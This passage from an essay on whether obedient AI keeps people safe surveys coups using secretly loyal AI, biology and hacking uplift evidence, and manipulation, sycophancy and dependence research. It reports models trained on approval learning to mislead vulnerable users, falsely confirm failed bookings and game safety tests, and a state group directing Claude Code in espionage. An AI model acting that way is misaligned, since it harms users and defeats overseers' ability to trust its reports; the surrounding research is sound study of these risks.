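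Governments and thieves can gain the same control over a model as its developer. A government can compel a company's staff to retrain the model, and a thief who has the weights can retrain it himself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that intruders have breached even organisations that invest heavily in security, such as the CIA, the NSA, Google and Microsoft. Publishing the weights lets anyone retrain the model, but keeping them secret leaves that power with a few people, so neither policy reduces every kind of misuse.

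Some measures avoid the tradeoff between misuse and misalignment. External risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less competitive pressure should reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that governance generally avoids the tradeoff better than technical alignment work does. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the system, as well as by users.

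### Seizure of power by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines coups, the most direct way for people to gain domination through obedient AI systems. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and police, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

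Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways people could misuse obedient systems. A head of state or a company could deploy systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law or the institution. Insiders at a developer could give a system a secret loyalty that persists when armies and ministries adopt the system. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use this lead before others caught up.

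Secret loyalty is the hardest case for the hopeful argument. The system would be intent-aligned with someone its users don't know about, and a ministry that used it carefully and found it helpful every day would see no sign of the problem. Only people who can inspect how the developer trained the system have much chance of finding the loyalty, and even they don't yet have reliable methods.

To reduce these risks, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make systems refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and protect them against tampering. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single office has a monopoly on them.

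No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the claim that one could happen is an extrapolation. Such a coup would require AI systems to control drones and other weapons, or at least the communications and administration that armed forces depend on. If a state kept people in those positions, they could still refuse to take part, although this arrangement might be slower and more expensive. A group wouldn't need a superintelligence, only systems that can replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and those could arrive earlier.

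### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the most basic danger of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or the system itself wields that power. He notes that quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics but also led to nuclear weapons, and that people could hardly have had the benefits without the danger. An ASI would speed up the discovery of both useful and destructive technologies.

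Nielsen then asks whether the discoveries might include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most people. Bostrom called the idea that such a technology exists the Vulnerable World hypothesis. If it is true, a few people with the wish and the means could cause that catastrophe. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to cause an apocalypse, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The cult mostly lacked competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

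A careful developer can make its own system refuse people who would misuse it, but Nielsen does not expect this protection to hold, because armies, intelligence agencies and open-source groups will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. He also thinks that an unrestricted system is inherently easier to build than a restricted one, because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people never fully agree on the restrictions.

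Nielsen also claims that alignment work may increase the danger. RLHF made chatbots polite enough to become popular products, and their popularity drew capital and talent into the race to build more powerful systems. He complains that people mistake control over a superintelligence for safety from it, though he does not oppose aligning systems.

The argument has gaps, some of which Nielsen acknowledges. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and he compares the present debate to the early study of climate change, when leading scientists relied on toy models and reached opposite conclusions. His claim about RLHF is also hard to test, since companies might have found another way to make chatbots appealing. Finally, laws and institutions improved as individuals gained destructive power, though a sceptic thousands of years ago could have predicted that a thousandfold increase in that power would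 ruin civilisation. Nielsen accepts this but sees no guarantee that they will improve fast enough next time.

Spreading access to these systems increases the risk he worries about, an attack by a lone individual, but reduces the risk of a coup, because a small group can dominate everyone else most easily when nobody else has comparable systems. Davidson and his co-authors try to limit both risks by proposing to give access to several accountable bodies, but not to everyone.

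### Evidence from biology

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is routinely used in research. One group had the internet, and the other also had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, were off.

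Only four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Participants with LLMs succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

In a later analysis of the combined tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs modestly reducing that chance or more than doubling it.

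The trial therefore provides evidence against a very large effect on the average beginner, but little evidence for or against a moderate one. The designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial may understate the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only after the first month. Most participants were undergraduates, whereas the risk to the public depends on the few most capable and determined people who try. The trial may also overstate what a novice could achieve alone, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

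Whether better models would change these poor results depends on what caused them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners lacked practical skill that is hard to learn from text. But the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Better models could largely eliminate the wrong advice but would do little to supply the practical skill.

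OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and differs only in which requests it answers and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent of questions and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly. Since the weights are the same, the difference comes from the safeguards. OpenAI rates Rosalind "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below its top rating of "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the model's safeguards.

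Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, however, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. These results are graders' opinions, not a comparison with a control group. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not said what result would have crossed the threshold.

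Outside testers found no sudden jump in OpenAI's next flagship either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and a gap in the safeguards. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

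A good result at launch may not last. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models SecureBio tracked in October and early November 2026 were stable, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

None of these newer results comes from beginners working in a real laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, invents computational methods and runs a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests are closer to research than a quiz is, but they leave out the practical work that most people in the trial failed at.

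### Evidence from hacking

Attackers have already used AI for hacking against real targets. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

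A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The figures come from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check them.

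The campaign matters more to the hopeful argument than the laboratory trial does, because real operators used a commercial system, against its developer's wishes, to harm organisations that had no say in its use. The harm was limited and the system was much weaker than a superintelligence. Newer systems are more capable, and Infobae reports that OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

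### Whether attack or defence gains more

The main reply to all this is that defenders will have the same systems. Anthropic's investigators themselves used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up drug and vaccine discovery and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Homeland Security News Wire lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA and a start-up whose model is said to identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

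Nielsen calls the appeal to institutions and defensive technology the best sceptical response, and he expects it to work well in the short term. For thousands of innovations, people have fixed the early problems as they appeared. But he sees no reason why every weapon must have an equally good defence.

Protection depends heavily on how many things have to go right for the attacker and for the defenders. If a thousand hospitals each have a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting a hacker, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. A biological attack is different, because the attacker must complete several steps unnoticed. If he needs five and defenders have an even chance of stopping him at each, he succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, but they help to explain why RAND, according to Hindustan Times, advises combining restrictions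 on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

Such layers work only if they cover the tools that attackers use. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genome models to design working viruses that kill bacteria, and Hindustan Times notes that fairly small models can do this kind of work. Safeguards on the largest chatbots don't restrict a small model running on someone's own computer, so screening DNA orders may matter more in such cases.

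Defence also depends on speed. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a thousandfold in fifty days and a millionfold in a hundred. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Software defenders face a similar delay when a hospital takes weeks to install a repair. They could gain the advantage if they had the best systems first and used them to find and fix their own flaws before attackers get access, which is one purpose of restricted releases. They can also often restore data from a backup after a successful hack, but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, so a defence against pandemics that usually works may still not be good enough.

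In a coup, better defensive technology may not help, because the people seizing power may already command the systems meant to defend everyone else. Citizens' safety then depends on whether someone outside that group still has the authority and means to refuse them.

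## Whether people can avoid manipulation by being careful

Premise 2 of the hopeful argument is that people avoid the uses of a system that would manipulate or trap them. Few people can do anything about a hacker or a coup, but it seems that each person could avoid these uses by paying attention. Whether they can depends on how manipulation happens and what a careful person can do against it.

### Manipulation, persuasion, flattery and addictive design

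Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that bypasses their judgement. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her savings. An adviser who shows her her current fees is persuading her, because she can check the figures and weigh them. If he falsely says that the offer ends tonight, he is manipulating her, because the lie makes her think she has no time to compare her options.

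Flattery is praise or agreement that goes beyond what the facts support. It is often harmless, but it can replace the reasons that should guide a decision, as when a client moves her money because her adviser keeps admiring her financial instincts. Addictive design keeps people using a product longer than they would choose on reflection, and it can do so without changing their beliefs.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts cases by four features: whether the system gains from influencing people, whether it acts as if it had a plan to do so, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it does harm. Many philosophers treat hiddenness as the essential feature. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence will on average be more manipulative, but warns against tying the two too closely. A guilt trip, for example, can manipulate people without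 being hidden, since they often see exactly what the other person is doing and give in anyway.

### How manipulation arises without a manipulative aim

Chatbot developers can train a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If some users approve of being misled, this training rewards the model for misleading them, even if nobody at the company wants that and the model started out with no such tendency.

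In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from other language models playing the part of users. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In a booking task where users could not see the system's error messages, it learned to tell them that a failed booking had gone through.

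Most real users would presumably object to a chatbot that encouraged their worst habits, but the model also learned to treat users differently. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 approve of such encouragement and the other 980 approve only of honest advice. Honest advice for everyone gets 980 approvals and encouragement for everyone gets 20, but a model that encourages those 20 and advises the rest honestly gets all 1,000. When Williams and colleagues made just 2 per cent of their simulated users vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and behaved properly with the rest.

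The remedies the researchers tried were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When they gave trained models a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more strikingly, the models went to great lengths to justify whatever the training had rewarded. These results come from simulations, which show that the mechanism works but not how often it operates in commercial products.

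A company can get the same result from its business model alone. If it repeatedly tests two versions of an app and keeps the one that people use for longer, the app will eventually contain features that make it hard to leave, even if the designers never discussed manipulation.

This incentive also grows with the system's abilities. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system with little power over people gains nothing by trying to change them, whereas one that can influence them easily will often benefit from doing so. A superintelligence trained on approval could influence people very easily, so its incentive would be especially strong.

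Intent alignment excludes some of these cases. A system that is trying to do what its user wants will not lie to them about a booking. But a system aligned to a company that wants longer sessions can serve the company faithfully by making it hard for users to leave. Even when the system is aligned to the user, it matters whether "what the user wants" means the answer that pleases them now or the one they would be glad of next year.

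Being careful can protect people from manipulation only if they notice the influence, want to resist it and are able to leave.

### Noticing the influence

The largest trials of AI persuasion concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

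Instructions and further training mattered most. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. In another test, a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a leading commercial model. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point, so keeping personal details private would give people little protection.

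The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to give evidence, yet rewarding models for persuasion led them to make more false statements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared how persuasive AI systems and people were in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The experts could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. The table shows effects in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

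| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

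The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A platform could therefore weaken AI persuasion by slowing it down, but only the operator can decide to do that.

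Much of this was ordinary persuasion, since a person who changes her mind because of true and relevant facts is using her judgement. But participants could hardly tell which claims were true. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

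The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If each took two minutes to check, a careful listener would need more than an hour to verify a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Knowing the subject helped somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

The canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

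These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was too small to detect, and so was the effect of either the AI or the humans on a new donation. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every day.

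These results fall short of irresistible persuasion. Of the participants who at first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, and they were talking to a stranger about something with low stakes. The 2025 trials suggest that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points, and even that trend was unclear among the leading commercial models. Extrapolating from these figures to superintelligence is guesswork, but they are evidence against the idea that attentive people can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones in a long conversation.

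### Wanting to resist it

People can only resist influence that they object to, and they often like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models told them they were not in 51 per cent of cases on average.

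The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The half given a sycophantic version came away more convinced than the rest that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effect hardly depended on personality or attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but did not follow up to see who apologised.

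Evidence about everyday use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and on a test set over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The ratings covered three ways in which a conversation could leave a person less in charge of their own life:

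- **Reality distortion**, where the user may come away with false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed that strangers and relatives were conspiring against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion**, where the user lets the AI decide what is right. Claude might declare a partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants from the relationship.
- **Action distortion**, where the user hands over personal decisions. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had written, apparently word for word.

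Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent), and severe potential for the other two types was rarer. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

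People in these cases typically asked Claude for confirmation, received it and built on it. In most cases Claude had not pushed a false idea on a reluctant user. People also seldom objected when Claude judged someone's character. Warning them to be careful would do little good, because they were getting what they had asked for.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, often a statement of regret. Training a model on these ratings without correction would reward some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues worry about. They also tested a scoring model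 of the kind used in training, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the worrying answers.

The study measures potential harm in single conversations. A transcript doesn't show a person's values, so nobody can tell from it whether the message Claude drafted said what the sender would have wanted to say. It also doesn't show what happened next. The user may have thrown the message away, or talked to a sister who changed his mind. He may also have sent it, lost a friend and never told Claude. Signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that their actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018 per cent. The study describes these figures as probable minimums.

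The data also don't show what the same people would have believed without Claude. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have found agreement on an internet forum instead. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

### Being able to leave

A person who notices the influence and dislikes it still has to stop using the system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. These apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37.4 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity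 or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit company designed for well-being, never did this.

In an experiment on whether the tactics work, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a friendly farewell, people stayed 16 seconds on average. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2, but they did not report looking forward to the rest of the conversation any more than the others did. Across all the tactics, about three-quarters of those who kept writing also repeated that they wanted to go, and many stayed out of politeness.

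The delays were short, and a button for ending the chat was on the screen throughout, so this is evidence that people were pressured to stay, but not that they were prevented from leaving. Leaving is harder for people who have come to rely on a system over months or years.

Other people's choices can also make it harder to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered American college students real money to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, which economists would usually take to mean that users benefit from the apps. But users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

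The two sets of answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing, but would miss less if everyone left. She can therefore see the problem clearly and still be right to stay while her friends do.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a companion app does not become more useful when a user's friends have it, so the same trap may not form. The trap is more likely where people compete. A charity that refuses to use an AI fundraiser could lose donors to one that does, and a candidate without AI persuaders may lose to a rival who has them. These are inferences from the persuasion trials, and no one has measured such a trap for AI.

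Other people's carelessness can also affect a careful person. A voter who never discusses politics with a chatbot still lives under the government that other voters elect. In Sharma and colleagues' data, possible reality distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking and feeling. A man who has never used AI can therefore be affected if his wife's chatbot labels him a narcissist. If the sycophancy experiments are a guide, someone who uses a flattering chatbot is also less likely to apologise to him after a quarrel.

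### Four replies

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 0.076 per cent, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. An individual's risk also builds up with each conversation. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had 1,000 in a year would have about a 53 per cent chance of at least one such conversation. But the risk is concentrated, so a programmer faces much less and a lonely person in a crisis may face much more. Low rates therefore support the claim that most people are safe in most conversations with present systems, but the hopeful argument requires a stronger claim.

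Another reply is that people will learn to resist manipulation, as they learned to distrust advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this. On a 100-point scale, people's wish to quit an app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after an AI companion "grabbed" the user's arm and refused to let him go. But the tactic that had kept people longest was a promise of one more thing to say, and people's wish to quit after it averaged only 43, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies may therefore learn from users' reactions to drop the crude methods and keep the ones that don't annoy people.

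Labelling AI-generated messages is a popular proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labels make these messages less persuasive. A reader can learn from a label that an AI wrote a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Labels could still help people who have decided not to discuss politics with machines.

Competition might also help, since anyone who dislikes being pressured can choose an app like Flourish. This works when customers can recognise the better product, but in the sycophancy experiments participants preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. A company that made its chatbot more candid could lose users to a more flattering rival, unless customers had some independent measure of how the product affects them over time.

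### The European ban

If individuals cannot protect themselves, the law can restrict what companies offer them. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

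Both provisions cover systems that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. A company whose app has that effect cannot defend itself merely by saying it was aiming for something else, such as longer sessions. Under the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm either. This approach suits manipulation that arises from training much better than a rule about motives would.

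The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a chatbot trained on approval, because it may have no purpose in the ordinary sense. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the law was final, discusses a proposal to count a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test would distinguish systematic manipulation from chance influence without requiring the system to think as a human does.

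Much of what the experiments found would probably still be legal. Keeping someone in a chat for another 80 seconds is hardly significant harm, although harms can accumulate over time, according to the introductory text. It would be difficult to prove that a particular user would have apologised to his brother without the flattery. Persuading voters with facts is not manipulation, even if the result is one-sided.

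Enforcing the ban also depends on finding cases of manipulation. If a model manipulates only the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable to it, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. The company can search its records for such users far more easily than the inspector can, so the ban will work better if regulators can require the company to do so.

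## How reliance on a helpful system becomes dependence

The European ban doesn't cover a system that helps people honestly until they can no longer manage without it. Such a system can trap people even when each use is sensible, so being careful may not be enough to make premise 2 true.

### Reliance, lost skill, attachment and dependence

People rely on a system when they act on its output without checking it, or let it do work they would otherwise do themselves. Dependence is reliance they can no longer end without serious loss. Losing a skill or becoming emotionally attached can turn reliance into dependence, but neither always does.

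Suppose a driver has followed her phone's directions for ten years and can no longer cross town with a paper map. She relies on the phone and has lost a skill, but she does not depend on it, because if it fails she can follow road signs, ask a passer-by and arrive a little late. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less in control of their life.

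If an ambulance driver cannot find his way without his phone, losing it could delay him by ten minutes, which may kill a patient. He therefore depends on the phone unless he has a fallback, such as a colleague who can direct him by radio.

Dependence can also develop even when people keep their skills. Suppose a hospital's system checks prescriptions so well that the hospital cuts its pharmacists from twelve to three. The remaining three may still know how to check prescriptions by hand, but they cannot do the work of twelve. If the system also reads scans and assigns beds, switching it off could lead to patients' deaths, even though the hospital's doctors are as skilled as before.

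People can also become dependent on a system through emotional attachment. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening could stop without any practical difficulty, but he still depends on it if losing it would seriously distress him.

In all these cases, dependence is defined by what would happen if the system stopped. That is hard to judge from good daily results, so a hospital may find out how dependent it is only when the system fails.

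### A model of growing reliance

An AI that can only give advice seems safe, because people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people have this freedom in any single exchange but can lose it over a long relationship. He represents reliance by a number e between 0 and 1, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice, the new value of e is:

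(1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here h is how much a message builds reliance and d is the rate at which reliance decays. The term 1 − e is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as that share shrinks.

Suppose h is 0.10, d is 0.02 and the person at first ignores the advice completely. Reliance is 0.10 after one round and 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.188 after two. It reaches about 0.60 after 10 rounds and 0.77 after 20, and approaches h/(h + d), or about 0.83, where growth and decay balance. If the messages stopped building reliance once it reached 0.60, it would take about 34 rounds to fall by half. These values are only illustrative, but they show how people could acquire a habit much faster than they lose it.

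Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says. In symbols, this is:

W = max over the person's plans of (min over the adviser's messages of V)

V is the value of the result to the person. W is the highest value that a plan can guarantee the person, whatever messages the adviser sends. A plan covers only what the person does when they are not following the advice.

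In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. If reliance is 0.60 and an adviser always recommended the easy task, the person would choose it in 60 per cent of rounds. They can therefore guarantee an average of only 0.40 per round. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, they get the full 1 per round, but they can still guarantee only 0.40.

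Philosophers disagree about whether a person who still gets good advice, but has lost the guarantee that it will stay good, is already worse off, like someone who lives under a benevolent master. But if a fault or a new owner later makes the advice worse, the person will still follow much of it.

Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by using its extra influence to recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad as the worst the less influential adviser can do.

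### When it pays to build reliance

Training a system on approval may reward it for making people rely on it. In Oberman's example, the system can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. The second choice immediately lowers approval by 0.1. But people who already rely on the system rate the same answer more highly, so raising reliance from 0 to 0.01 increases approval by 0.01 in every later round.

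Reliance does not decay in this example, and approval in each round counts 95 per cent as much as approval in the round before. In a session of n rounds, it pays to build reliance in the first round if:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) > 0.1

The left side is 0.097 for fifteen rounds and 0.102 for sixteen. The system that earns the most approval therefore builds reliance in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one, even though its training reward is the same in both.

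This switch has little effect in a sixteen-round session, where only the opening message is worth using to build reliance, and reliance ends at 0.01. In an open-ended relationship, Oberman's formula gives 64 such messages in a row, after which reliance stays at about 0.47. Developers who test a system only in short sessions could miss this behaviour.

Oberman concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence. But a more intelligent system may be better at winning trust, which would give it a higher h. If h is 0.10 and the other numbers stay the same, building reliance is already advantageous in a session of three rounds. A limit on session length that works for present systems might therefore fail for a superintelligence.

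### Which limits work

Oberman compares three limits that a developer or regulator could impose on an adviser.

| Limit | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A check at launch that people do not yet rely on the system | It establishes how much they rely on it that day | Reliance can grow afterwards, even if every message passes the same check |
| A cap on reliance, set from outside | It limits how much of their guarantee people can lose | The system can still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and the cap does not undo earlier harm |
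| A regular reset that ends the relationship | If it comes soon enough, building reliance no longer pays | People who trust the system from the start may still follow it closely |

The cap's weakness is clearest when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose a man has only a one-in-twenty chance of following each piece of advice, and his adviser tells him in every round to put his savings into a worthless fund. After 50 rounds, the chance that he has done so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

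A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and a reset discards memory that may have made the system more useful. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap may use AI, so the cap may not stay independent of the systems it is meant to limit.

The model leaves out changes in what people want. It also does not account for people using advice to make their own plans, like a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. It uses a single number for reliance in every part of life. It also omits loss of skill, and Oberman notes that a reset does not restore abilities that people have lost through disuse.

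The model leaves out the quality of the advice, which is the omission that matters most to the hopeful argument. In the model, only certain messages build reliance, and the most helpful answer is not one of them. An intent-aligned system whose operator does not want people to become reliant would have no reason to send those messages, so Oberman's results about incentives would not apply to it.

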